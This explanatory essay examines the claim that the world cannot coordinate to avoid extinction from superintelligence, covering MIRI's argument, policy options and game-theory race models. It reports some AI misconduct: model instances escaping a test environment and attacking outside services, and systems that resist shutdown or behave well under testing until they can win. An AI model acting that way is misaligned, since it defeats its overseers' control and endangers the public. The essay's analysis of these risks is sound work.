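# The Claim That Humanity Cannot Coordinate to Avoid Extinction from Superintelligence

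## Superintelligence, extinction, and who would have to agree

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, from scientific research to persuasion and military planning. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and some of the researchers closest to the work think it could kill everyone. People who hear this warning often answer that nobody can do anything about it, because the companies are rivals, as are the United States and China, and they could never all agree to hold back. This is a claim about coordination, which here means that each party holds back on condition that the others do too. Judging the claim requires knowing what the danger is supposed to be, how seriously informed people take it, and who would have to hold back.

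The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired a second, much looser use. In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. US official documents may therefore use "Super Intelligence" to refer to ordinary AI systems such as chatbots.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

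The leading systems are large language models, which developers train first on enormous amounts of text and then on carrying out tasks. Many now run as agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, writing code and using other software. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites measurements showing that the length of the longest software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human would need, doubles roughly every seven months. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI says current systems are superhuman at software engineering and have made breakthroughs in mathematics. Control over these systems has not improved as quickly. In July 2026, according to IFP, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of a closed test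 environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then advances the research further. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that this is starting to happen across the industry and that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). IFP reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers with similar time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple forecast by the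 research organisation METR has AI doing over 99% of the tasks by 2032. In August it was less clear whether AI as a whole was improving faster as a result. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a new and higher trend, but those of the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. Full automation might do no more than sustain the present pace if data run short or if gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, fail to carry over to messier work.

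### The argument for extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first posted *The Problem*, a compact statement of the case, in 2025, after about two decades of work on the subject. The argument has five steps.

1. Capability does not stop at the human level. In three days AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding hardware to a computer is far easier than enlarging a brain. MIRI takes as a lower bound a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, which comes to about two hundred years of thought every week. Experiments would slow such a nation down, MIRI grants, but it would still move extraordinarily quickly.

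2. A system that can finish long and difficult tasks behaves as though it had goals. It needs no feelings for this. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has none, and it still finds a way around whatever stands between it and a win. Companies train for this persistence because it is useful. But for almost any goal, a shutdown is one more obstacle, and money, computers and influence are a help.

3. The goals will probably not be the ones the developers meant. Engineers do not write goals into a modern AI. They run a training process that rewards certain behaviour, and they cannot yet read off what internal machinery produces it. MIRI's analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat, who went on to invent junk food.

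4. Such a system would come into conflict with humans over resources. People depend on air, water, food and sunlight, and nearly any very large project could use the same matter and energy. People could also build a rival system, which is a reason to remove them. Malice plays no part in this; builders bear no grudge against the crabgrass on a construction site.

5. There is no second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but tests on a system too weak to seize control may not show what a stronger one would do, and once a system is strong enough, a failure leaves nobody to learn from it.

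MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. An estimate that high requires high confidence in every step of the argument, and in my reading of the dispute, some steps are much less secure than others.

Evidence from existing machines best supports the first two. The July incident bears on the third because nobody at OpenAI asked for attacks on outside companies. However, the systems involved were well short of superintelligence.

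People who accept most of the other steps disagree about the fifth. A dangerous system will differ from the ones that researchers can safely test, but the lessons of testing may still hold, depending on which differences matter. MIRI argues that a capable system with the wrong goals would do best to behave well until it could win, so researchers would see good behaviour in a test whether or not the system was safe. Amodei is more hopeful about learning from weaker systems. Today's models can already deceive and cheat, which makes their failures worth studying, and he believes that even an extra year or two of such study could greatly reduce the risk.

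### How far informed people disagree

MIRI is near the pessimistic end of the range. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Others who are alarmed give lower and less settled numbers. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as calling a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years reasonable and, on another occasion, putting the risk above 50%. Nobody has a method for calculating such figures, so they are best treated as a rough measure of worry.

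Many people at the companies think the danger is serious but can be reduced. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that two colleagues publicly agreed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei sounds calmer. According to Semafor, he warned in January 2026 against both "doomerism" and dismissiveness. In November he wrote that with the right choices the risks can become "very small" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The two positions are compatible because Amodei's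 estimate depends on the right choices being made, and the industry has not made all of them.

Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. VandeHei and Allen, after months of conversations with dozens of insiders, think it reckless to dismiss the warnings for that reason. A resignation is some evidence that the person resigning is sincere, but not that they are right. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

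The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport rejects the first step of the argument. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that larger language models will not be nearly enough, and that recursive self-improvement is a trope futurists have repeated since the 1960s. IFP's figures make the last point harder to defend as stated, because AI now does a measurable part of the research, but they do not show that the process leads to superintelligence. Newport attributes the July incident to negligence by a company obsessed with a distant goal, and he wants outside intervention to prevent similar incidents. People can therefore support restraining these companies even if they consider extinction from superintelligence a fantasy.

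Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises for a claim so large that it needs extraordinary evidence.

### Whose restraint matters

The first parties are the handful of frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI took part in a White House meeting on AI safety in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. China has its own developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

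Nvidia, which was at the same meeting, belongs to a second group, the companies behind the most advanced chips. Developers need these chips for compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that TSMC depends on. A government can restrict what these firms sell even if they don't share anyone's fears about AI, and IFP recommends tighter American controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment.

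The consent of the American and Chinese governments matters most, because each has authority over major developers and can keep a national effort going if its companies lose interest. The two governments already have some contact about AI. Amodei mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and IFP refers to a bilateral dialogue.

Some companies, states and smaller groups that cannot build a frontier model today may be able to in five or fifteen years. Cheaper computing would help them, as would stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. These later entrants matter more the longer restraint has to last.

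### Four forms of restraint

The mildest form is shared safety standards for testing models, guarding them and reporting accidents, with no limit on how fast capabilities grow. Six companies signed a voluntary accord of this kind in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Standards can also be compulsory. In June, Amodei called for binding rules on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aircraft.

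Pacing goes further, by deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. For Amodei, whose plan starts with one company and extends to the industry in democracies and then to the world, pacing means that developers take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. IFP's narrower version would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage companies that cross them to move people and compute into safety work or into applying the AI they already have. Capabilities might still improve much faster under this version than they do today, so support for "pacing" can mean rather little until the speaker says how strict a limit they want.

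A pause would temporarily stop the development of more capable AI, while a ban would prohibit building superintelligence, with no fixed end date. MIRI wants a worldwide ban that lasts at least until scientists agree that building superintelligence would not destroy humanity. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and preparing the chain of command for a shutdown. Other groups have drafted treaties with similar aims.

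These forms differ in who has to join and in what somebody has to check.

| Form | Who has to take part | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards | One company can start; the benefit grows as other frontier developers join | Test results, safeguards and accident reports |
| Pacing | The leading developers, with government support where the law obstructs agreements between them; China too, if its developers are close behind | The speed of progress inside companies, including on unreleased models |
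| Pause | Every developer near the frontier, in the United States, China and elsewhere | That nobody is training a more capable model or running the research for one |
| Ban | Every state that could host a project, the chip supply chain and, in time, later entrants | Where advanced chips are and what they are doing, for as long as the ban lasts |

How much restraint is enough depends on who is right about the danger. If Amodei is right, pacing could give safety research the time it needs. If MIRI is right, standards and pacing would only postpone the disaster, and preventing it would take a ban or a pause long enough to resemble one. The claim that the world cannot coordinate may therefore be true of a decades-long ban but false of a slower pace for the next two years.

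## What "we cannot coordinate" says, premise by premise

People usually make the impossibility claim in a single sentence, such as "the companies will never agree" or "China will never stop." The full claim is that the world cannot achieve any form of coordination that could prevent extinction from superintelligence. The reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Each company and each state gains by building more capable AI, whatever the others do.
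2. Too few of the people in charge will believe in the danger in time to act on it.
3. Nobody can verify that the others have stopped.
4. Nobody can compel a party that refuses to stop.
5. One defector, meaning a party that goes on building while the others hold back, is enough to cause the disaster.

Therefore no agreement able to prevent the disaster will hold.

### Which premises the conclusion depends on

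The incentive to build and the lack of enforcement are nearly enough to make the argument. If every party gains by building and nobody can compel anybody to stop, they will all build. But that assumes a lot about every company and state. If a single defector is enough, a pessimist can assume much less, namely that one capable party wants to build and nobody can stop it. This version is the hardest to answer, because showing that nine developers in ten would gladly hold back would not refute it.

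However, this depends heavily on what "capable" means. A defector with advanced chips, good researchers and a recent model might well be enough, but a country ten years behind the frontier is not, at least this year or next, whatever its intentions.

The premise about belief mainly supports the one about incentives, since a government that sees no danger in superintelligence sees only gains from building it. The conclusion does not strictly depend on the belief premise. A ruler who fully believed in the danger might still build superintelligence for fear that a rival would build it first, and one who thought extinction absurd might agree to hold back out of worry about cyberattacks or unemployment.

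Verification matters because it lets developers respond to cheating, a possibility that "whatever the others do" leaves out. Suppose two developers each make a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if the other verifiably does the same, and each can tell within a month if the other has started again. A developer that cheats gains a month's lead and then loses the agreement. If the lead is worth less to each developer than the agreement, the agreement can hold even though neither can compel the other. The pessimist therefore has to show either that a developer would still gain by cheating after the others respond, or that the others would notice too late to respond.

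Amodei gives the fullest statement of the claim by a developer in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that a company declining to follow it would barely delay the result, because competitors would soon get there. Even if all the democracies halted, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep building. He cannot see how anyone would convince them to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt. His argument relies on incentives, enforcement and the lone defector, but not on verification.

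Amodei then partly weakens it. He sees a path to "a slight moderation" in which democracies deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully, with a common legal framework to restrain their own companies. Withholding chips is a partial form of compulsion. He also reports that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation, because there are trillions of dollars a year to be made. His later call for pacing is hard to reconcile with "untenable".

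### Six meanings of "impossible"

People who agree that coordination is "impossible" may not agree about anything else, because the word has at least six meanings in these arguments. Different evidence counts against each meaning.

| Meaning | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary to physics or logic | "No arrangement could ever keep everyone from building it." | One coherent description of an arrangement that could |
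| Against every party's interest | "America and China would both be worse off if both held back." | Good reason to think that they would do better under mutual restraint than in a race |
| Very unlikely | "Trump and Xi are never going to sign that." | Only a signed agreement would settle it, but serious negotiations would make it less credible |
| Too slow | "By the time Congress acts, it will be over." | Governments acting within months, or AI advancing slowly enough to wait for them |
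| Too costly | "A pause would wreck the economy." | An estimate of the cost that is small beside the expected loss from carrying on |
| Undesirable | "We would be fools to give up what superintelligence could do for us." | A better argument about the dangers and benefits; evidence about treaties is beside the point |

Few people, when pressed, defend the claim as a matter of physics or logic. Amodei comes closest in the January essay, where he writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. Even if he is right, it only follows that people cannot avoid it forever. What they do could still determine whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060.

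The companies are plainly racing, but that does not show that racing is in their interests. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that going fast is not clearly good even selfishly (Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*). Whether it is good for a party depends on how much danger that party expects.

Most expert comment in September 2026 was about how likely a slowdown was. Ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, experts thought they were unlikely to agree to one (Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the industry's competing incentives could make one unlikely. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues, "Don't count them out either." One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling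 for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, which the superpowers did sign.

Estimates like these also change with events. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July, surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it noticeably raised his hopes. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published substantially more optimistic probabilities, while stressing that they were guesses. A low probability of success is a reason to prepare for failure, but it justifies giving up only if the chance isn't worth the effort and sacrifice of trying. With everyone's life at stake, even a 5% chance is worth a good deal.

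The claim that institutions move too slowly has better support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and in June he thought even the early measures then under discussion were at least a year behind the technology. He also found policymakers unusually open to action because they could by then see the evidence of risk. People can reduce slowness, unlike the other obstacles, by preparing before they have decided anything. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for this preparation rather than for a slowdown. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, which the world "today" lacks.

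*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. It also argues that a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress, because investors' momentum drives much of the current progress and is difficult to restart. This is a coherent case against pausing, but it fits badly with the idea that AI is unstoppable, because if frightened investors could end the boom, then the boom depends on decisions that people can change.

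### Alone or together, for how long, and how completely

Claims about coordination also differ in scope. The most confusion comes from the difference between one party stopping alone and all parties stopping together.

Writers argued over this premise in November 2026. Scott Alexander attacked a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition as saying that companies that take the danger seriously must stop, their employees must quit and concerned countries must restrict AI, even if they expect everyone else to keep racing. The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander. Decker argues that safety measures take money and time, so a company can adopt them only if it has a lead. Decker adds that if the leaders paused now, the trailing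 companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks.

That is a reasonable argument against the leaders pausing while the others carry on. It does not apply to a pause that the trailing companies also observe, and Alexander does not claim that it does. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. Under this fallback, according to *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), those companies would race ahead, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. The fallback is meant for a world that fails to agree on a wider pause, but it may still depend on a few rivals agreeing to pause when they are most tempted to continue.

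A developer can also pause first without committing to stay paused alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier developer stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to safety work and products, and start training again if nobody follows. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some months of its lead but keep its place in the industry. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause if others do is always easier to obtain than a unilateral pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do.

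Duration matters almost as much. A ban lasting decades has to survive changes of government and later entrants. A delay of a year or two faces fewer of both, and it may be worth more than it used to be. One observer whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think of slowing down as slightly delaying a roller coaster, but he changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers. He now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome.

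Some opponents of a short pause fear that it would become permanent. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange, because later generations won't forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. I would not rely much on either prediction, since nobody has ever paused an industry of this size. But fearing a permanent pause is a reason to want a fixed end date, and not necessarily a reason to oppose the pause.

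Finally, an agreement can be useful even if some parties break it. One that reduced the chance of extinction from 10% to 6% would save over 300 million lives in expectation, even though critics would call it a failure. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would start without the states least willing to join and try to draw them in later. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. If MIRI is right about the danger, partial compliance is worth much less, because a single project that reaches superintelligence kills everyone. It could still delay that outcome if the remaining project is slow.

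### How one version turns into another

If one party stops alone, its rivals will catch up. The most common mistake is to conclude from this that nobody will stop first, and therefore that nobody will stop. The last step follows only if the rivals cannot stop at the same time, or on condition that the others do. Evidence that a lone company would lose its lead does not show this. Showing it would take evidence that the parties could not check on each other, or that one of them would refuse any terms.

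In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said there cannot be a moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). This is plausible if only the United States stops, but it would not obviously lose anything relative to China under a moratorium that China also kept. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fact, arguing that because nobody will stop alone, everyone has to slow down together if humanity is to survive.

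Amodei's January argument is more careful, because he gives a separate reason to think autocracies would refuse. But he imagines the democracies stopping first and then asks how they could convince the rest. He says much less about a bargain in which American restraint depends on Chinese restraint from the start.

People make the same mistake about duration and compliance. They argue against an eighteen-month delay by citing the difficulty of policing computers for thirty years, or against an agreement that could tolerate some cheating by citing the near certainty that somebody will cheat. Optimists make the opposite mistake. The September accord on safety standards shows that six rival companies can sign something together, but none of them had to slow down, so it is weak evidence that they could agree to a pause and hardly any evidence that a worldwide ban is possible.

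### Grace's question

Grace had argued for taking a slowdown seriously since *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In April 2026 she was blunter in *An easy coordination problem?*, a short post made up mostly of questions, which challenges the common view that coordinating to avoid dangerous AI is incredibly hard. She points out that the people supposedly unable to stop the arms race include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, who have all said that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. She asks whether a mutual pause would really not happen if these four talked and decided they wanted one, and whether they could not win over the other people they needed or work out the verification.

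China's leader is one of those other people, and Grace asks what exactly the problem is in his case. She suggests that none of the executives may have his phone number, that he may refuse to talk to them, that they may have nothing he wants, or that he may be intent on building AI however dangerous it is to his own country. She finds it odd that they have not tried harder, given that they are so rich, clever and well connected, and that one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

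The post does a good job of shifting the burden of explanation to people who cite an "arms race" or "game theory", though it does not establish that a deal would be easy. Those terms are labels for a difficulty, and anyone who uses them should be able to say who would refuse, what they would refuse and why. Commenters on the post tried to do this.

One reader answered that the executives have less power than they seem to, because others may take power back from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis if AI progress stops. Musk has more power of his own, but he needs capital from investors who expect growth. Another commenter added that chief executives control their companies less than they like people to think. This seems to me the best reply, though it is a stronger argument that one company can't stop alone than that all of them can't stop together. A board has good reason to replace a chief executive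 who falls behind, but less reason if every rival has slowed down too. Investors might still take their money out of AI altogether.

Trust is another difficulty. A reader pointed out that Musk and Altman already made one deal, when they founded OpenAI together, and later fell out. The same reader suspected that some of the executives' talk of danger is opportunism or confusion. If so, Grace's puzzle disappears, because they never believed what they said.

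A more technical reply concerns what the leaders want. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI could settle for half of the world's resources each, or could race, with a 49% chance each of taking everything and a 2% chance of destroying the world. A leader who cared only about the expected share would slightly prefer to settle. One who valued having everything at more than about 2.04 times as much as having half would race. If the chance of destruction were 20%, leaving each company a 40% chance of winning, that threshold would rise to 2.5, so the temptation to race shrinks as the expected danger grows. The commenter also imagined a company convinced that a particular rival would certainly build a murderous system. It might feel obliged to win even if its own attempt had a 50% chance of going wrong, though a binding limit on both companies would serve it better if it could get one.

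The last reply came from a commenter who does not expect a pause. This commenter thought the people with the power to stop would have to be frightened themselves, and that this fear is missing. Even so, the commenter wanted advocates of a pause to think much harder about Grace's scenario, because it was difficult to see how else a pause would come about.

By September the scenario looked less fanciful. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) reports that Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said AI was moving too fast, and that all four were still building it. The White House science adviser told the companies they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. Each was free to stop alone, but Grace had asked about the four deciding to stop together. A serious joint attempt that failed would give the pessimists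 much better evidence than four separate statements of concern.

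## How the incentive to race depends on the danger people expect

The impossibility claim starts from the premise that each company and each state gains by building more capable AI, whatever the others do. Commentators usually describe this using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. But both points are also true of the stag hunt, a game in which an agreement can last without anyone to enforce it. The two games differ in what a company or state would do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back, and that depends largely on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

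### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the prisoner's dilemma to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If both betray each other, each serves five. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the other serves ten. Betrayal is better for each suspect whatever the other does, since it means no years instead of one, or five instead of ten. So both betray each other and serve five years, though each would have served one if both had stayed silent. Promising beforehand to stay silent doesn't help, because each does best to break the promise even when certain that the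 other will keep it.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they both wait for it, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who waits alone goes hungry. Each hunter will therefore do what they expect the other to do. This gives the game two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In one both hunters wait, and in the other both leave. A promise to wait can help here, because neither hunter has a reason to break it unless they suspect the other will.

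### Two states and four beliefs

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will decide. If both hold back, each gets 0. If either builds superintelligence and humanity survives, each side gains 5 from the new wealth and medicine. The winner also gains 10 from its power over the loser, and the loser loses 10, so the winner gets 15 in total and the loser gets −5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If humanity goes extinct, each side gets −100. The table shows one side's average payoffs under four beliefs about the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone.

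| Chance of extinction if anyone builds | Both hold | Race while the other holds | Both race | Hold while the other races | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 13.85 | 3.95 | −5.95 | Both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint |
| 10% | 0 | 3.5 | −5.5 | −14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −8 | −16 | −24 | Stag hunt |
| 20% with one racer, 50% with two | 0 | −8 | −47.5 | −24 | Holding is best whatever the other side does |

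If both sides put the risk of extinction at 1%, each expects to do better in a race than if nobody built anything, so neither wants a deal. People who hold this view and say that the world "can't coordinate" are misdescribing it, because they see no common interest that coordination could serve.

At 10%, a race is worse for both sides than mutual restraint, but a side that is certain the other will hold can still get 3.5 by racing. At 20%, racing against a side that holds yields −8, so each side would hold if it trusted the other to do the same. If it expected the other to race, it would still race, because racing would yield −16 and holding −24. The last row assumes that two hurried projects are much more dangerous than one, so a state does best to hold even if its rival is racing.

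A side that races alone gets 15 if humanity survives and −100 if it doesn't. If the chance of extinction is p, that averages 15(1 − p) − 100p, or 15 − 115p. This is above zero only when p is below 15/115, about 13%, so the temptation to race alone disappears above that point. If both sides race, each gets 5 − 105p on average, which falls below zero at 5/105, a little under 5%. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma exists only when p is between about 5% and 13%. Neither side wants an agreement if the danger is lower than that, and if it is higher, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping.

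The 13% threshold comes from invented payoffs, so it is not a real-world estimate, but the rule behind it is more general. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, analyses nearly the same game and finds that the threshold depends only on how the prize for winning compares with extinction. The threshold is 10% if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad losing would be does not affect the threshold, because a side that is sure its rival will hold does not risk losing.

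The post argues that the heads of most Western frontier developers already take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to be possible in principle. Amodei and Musk have put the danger at 10% or more, and Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible". But that conclusion also depends on how much they value winning relative to how much they dread extinction. A commenter pointed out that winning might mean using the resources of the whole reachable universe for one's own values. Someone who values that as much as they dread extinction has a threshold of 50%.

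The executives' statements about what they would do are more direct evidence, although the statements don't commit them to anything. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. People in a prisoner's dilemma would want to keep going while the others paused, so if the two men meant what they said, they are in a stag hunt.

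### Do other models agree?

Abraham and colleagues find the same division in a model where the countries face different choices. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all human mental work, and one of them is certain to succeed. Each picks either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. Coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and if either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Suppose a country can raise its chance of coming first from 50% to 75% by accelerating while its rival does not. Before subtracting c, its expected gain is a quarter of the difference between A and B. If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, both can stay at the baseline without either wanting to accelerate. Neither country can choose not to build AGI, so the result is more relevant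 to pacing than to a ban.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated rounds, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds an accumulating risk of catastrophe.

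States are rarely level with each other, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. If the states are equal, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If one state instead has a lead that would give it a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, this threshold falls to about 0.4 for the leader but rises to about 2.8 for the laggard, which has little chance of winning unless it races. Between those two thresholds, only the laggard has an incentive to break a mutual pause.

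Two members of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, co-wrote this paper, and one of its assumptions helps their case. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. This makes a pause more attractive than it would be if it only postponed the problem.

### Once the other side has started

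In the first three rows of the table, a state whose rival is racing does better by racing too. It gains 10(1 − p) points, where p is the chance of extinction. That is 9.9 points at 1%, 8 points at 20% and 1 point at 90%. Greater danger shrinks the gain but does not eliminate it, because the rival's project threatens everyone whether or not a second state joins the race.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory on this observation and makes the best formal case for pessimism. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, the other gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe ruins both. The loss from a catastrophe enters a player's payoff whether that player deploys or waits, so it cancels out when the player compares the two options. The players therefore deploy even in what Tan calls a "suicide region", where they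 expect to lose by deploying. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region, because the players expect to lose in more cases but still deploy. Even serious accidents would not deter them while the winner still stands to take nearly everything.

Tan explains why this result only seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues. The countries in their model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and treat the rival's acceleration as given. The cancellation is therefore a good reason to doubt that fear alone will stop a race. It doesn't show that two frightened players would refuse to stop together, because in Tan's model neither can make its restraint conditional on the other's.

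The cancellation also fails if a second racer adds to the danger. In the worked example, suppose that one racer alone creates a 20% chance of extinction. A state then does better to stay out if its entry would raise that chance above about 28%.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests that extra racers add danger. It models several teams that differ in ability and choose how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of care sets the chance of disaster. When nobody knows how able any team is, that chance is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity (how much each minds a rival's success) and μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1 and e is also 1, which means each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80%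 with five. With two teams, halving e would reduce the chance to zero.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that split limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are divided among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and a disaster becomes more likely. If the market is large enough, the companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

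Neither result proves that restraint is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that every team builds, and they suggest that friendlier teams could agree to leave the equilibrium.

Whether a state should hold depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold too. With the payoffs in the table, a state that holds while its rival races ends up 10(1 − p) worse off than if it had raced, and a state that races while its rival holds ends up 115p − 15 worse off than if it had held. At a 15% chance of extinction, a state should hold only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will. The confidence required falls to 50% at a 20% chance of extinction, 16% at 40%, and about 1% at 90%, the chance that MIRI's leaders believe in. Greater danger thus makes mutual trust much easier to achieve, though it hardly changes what a state should do once trust has failed.

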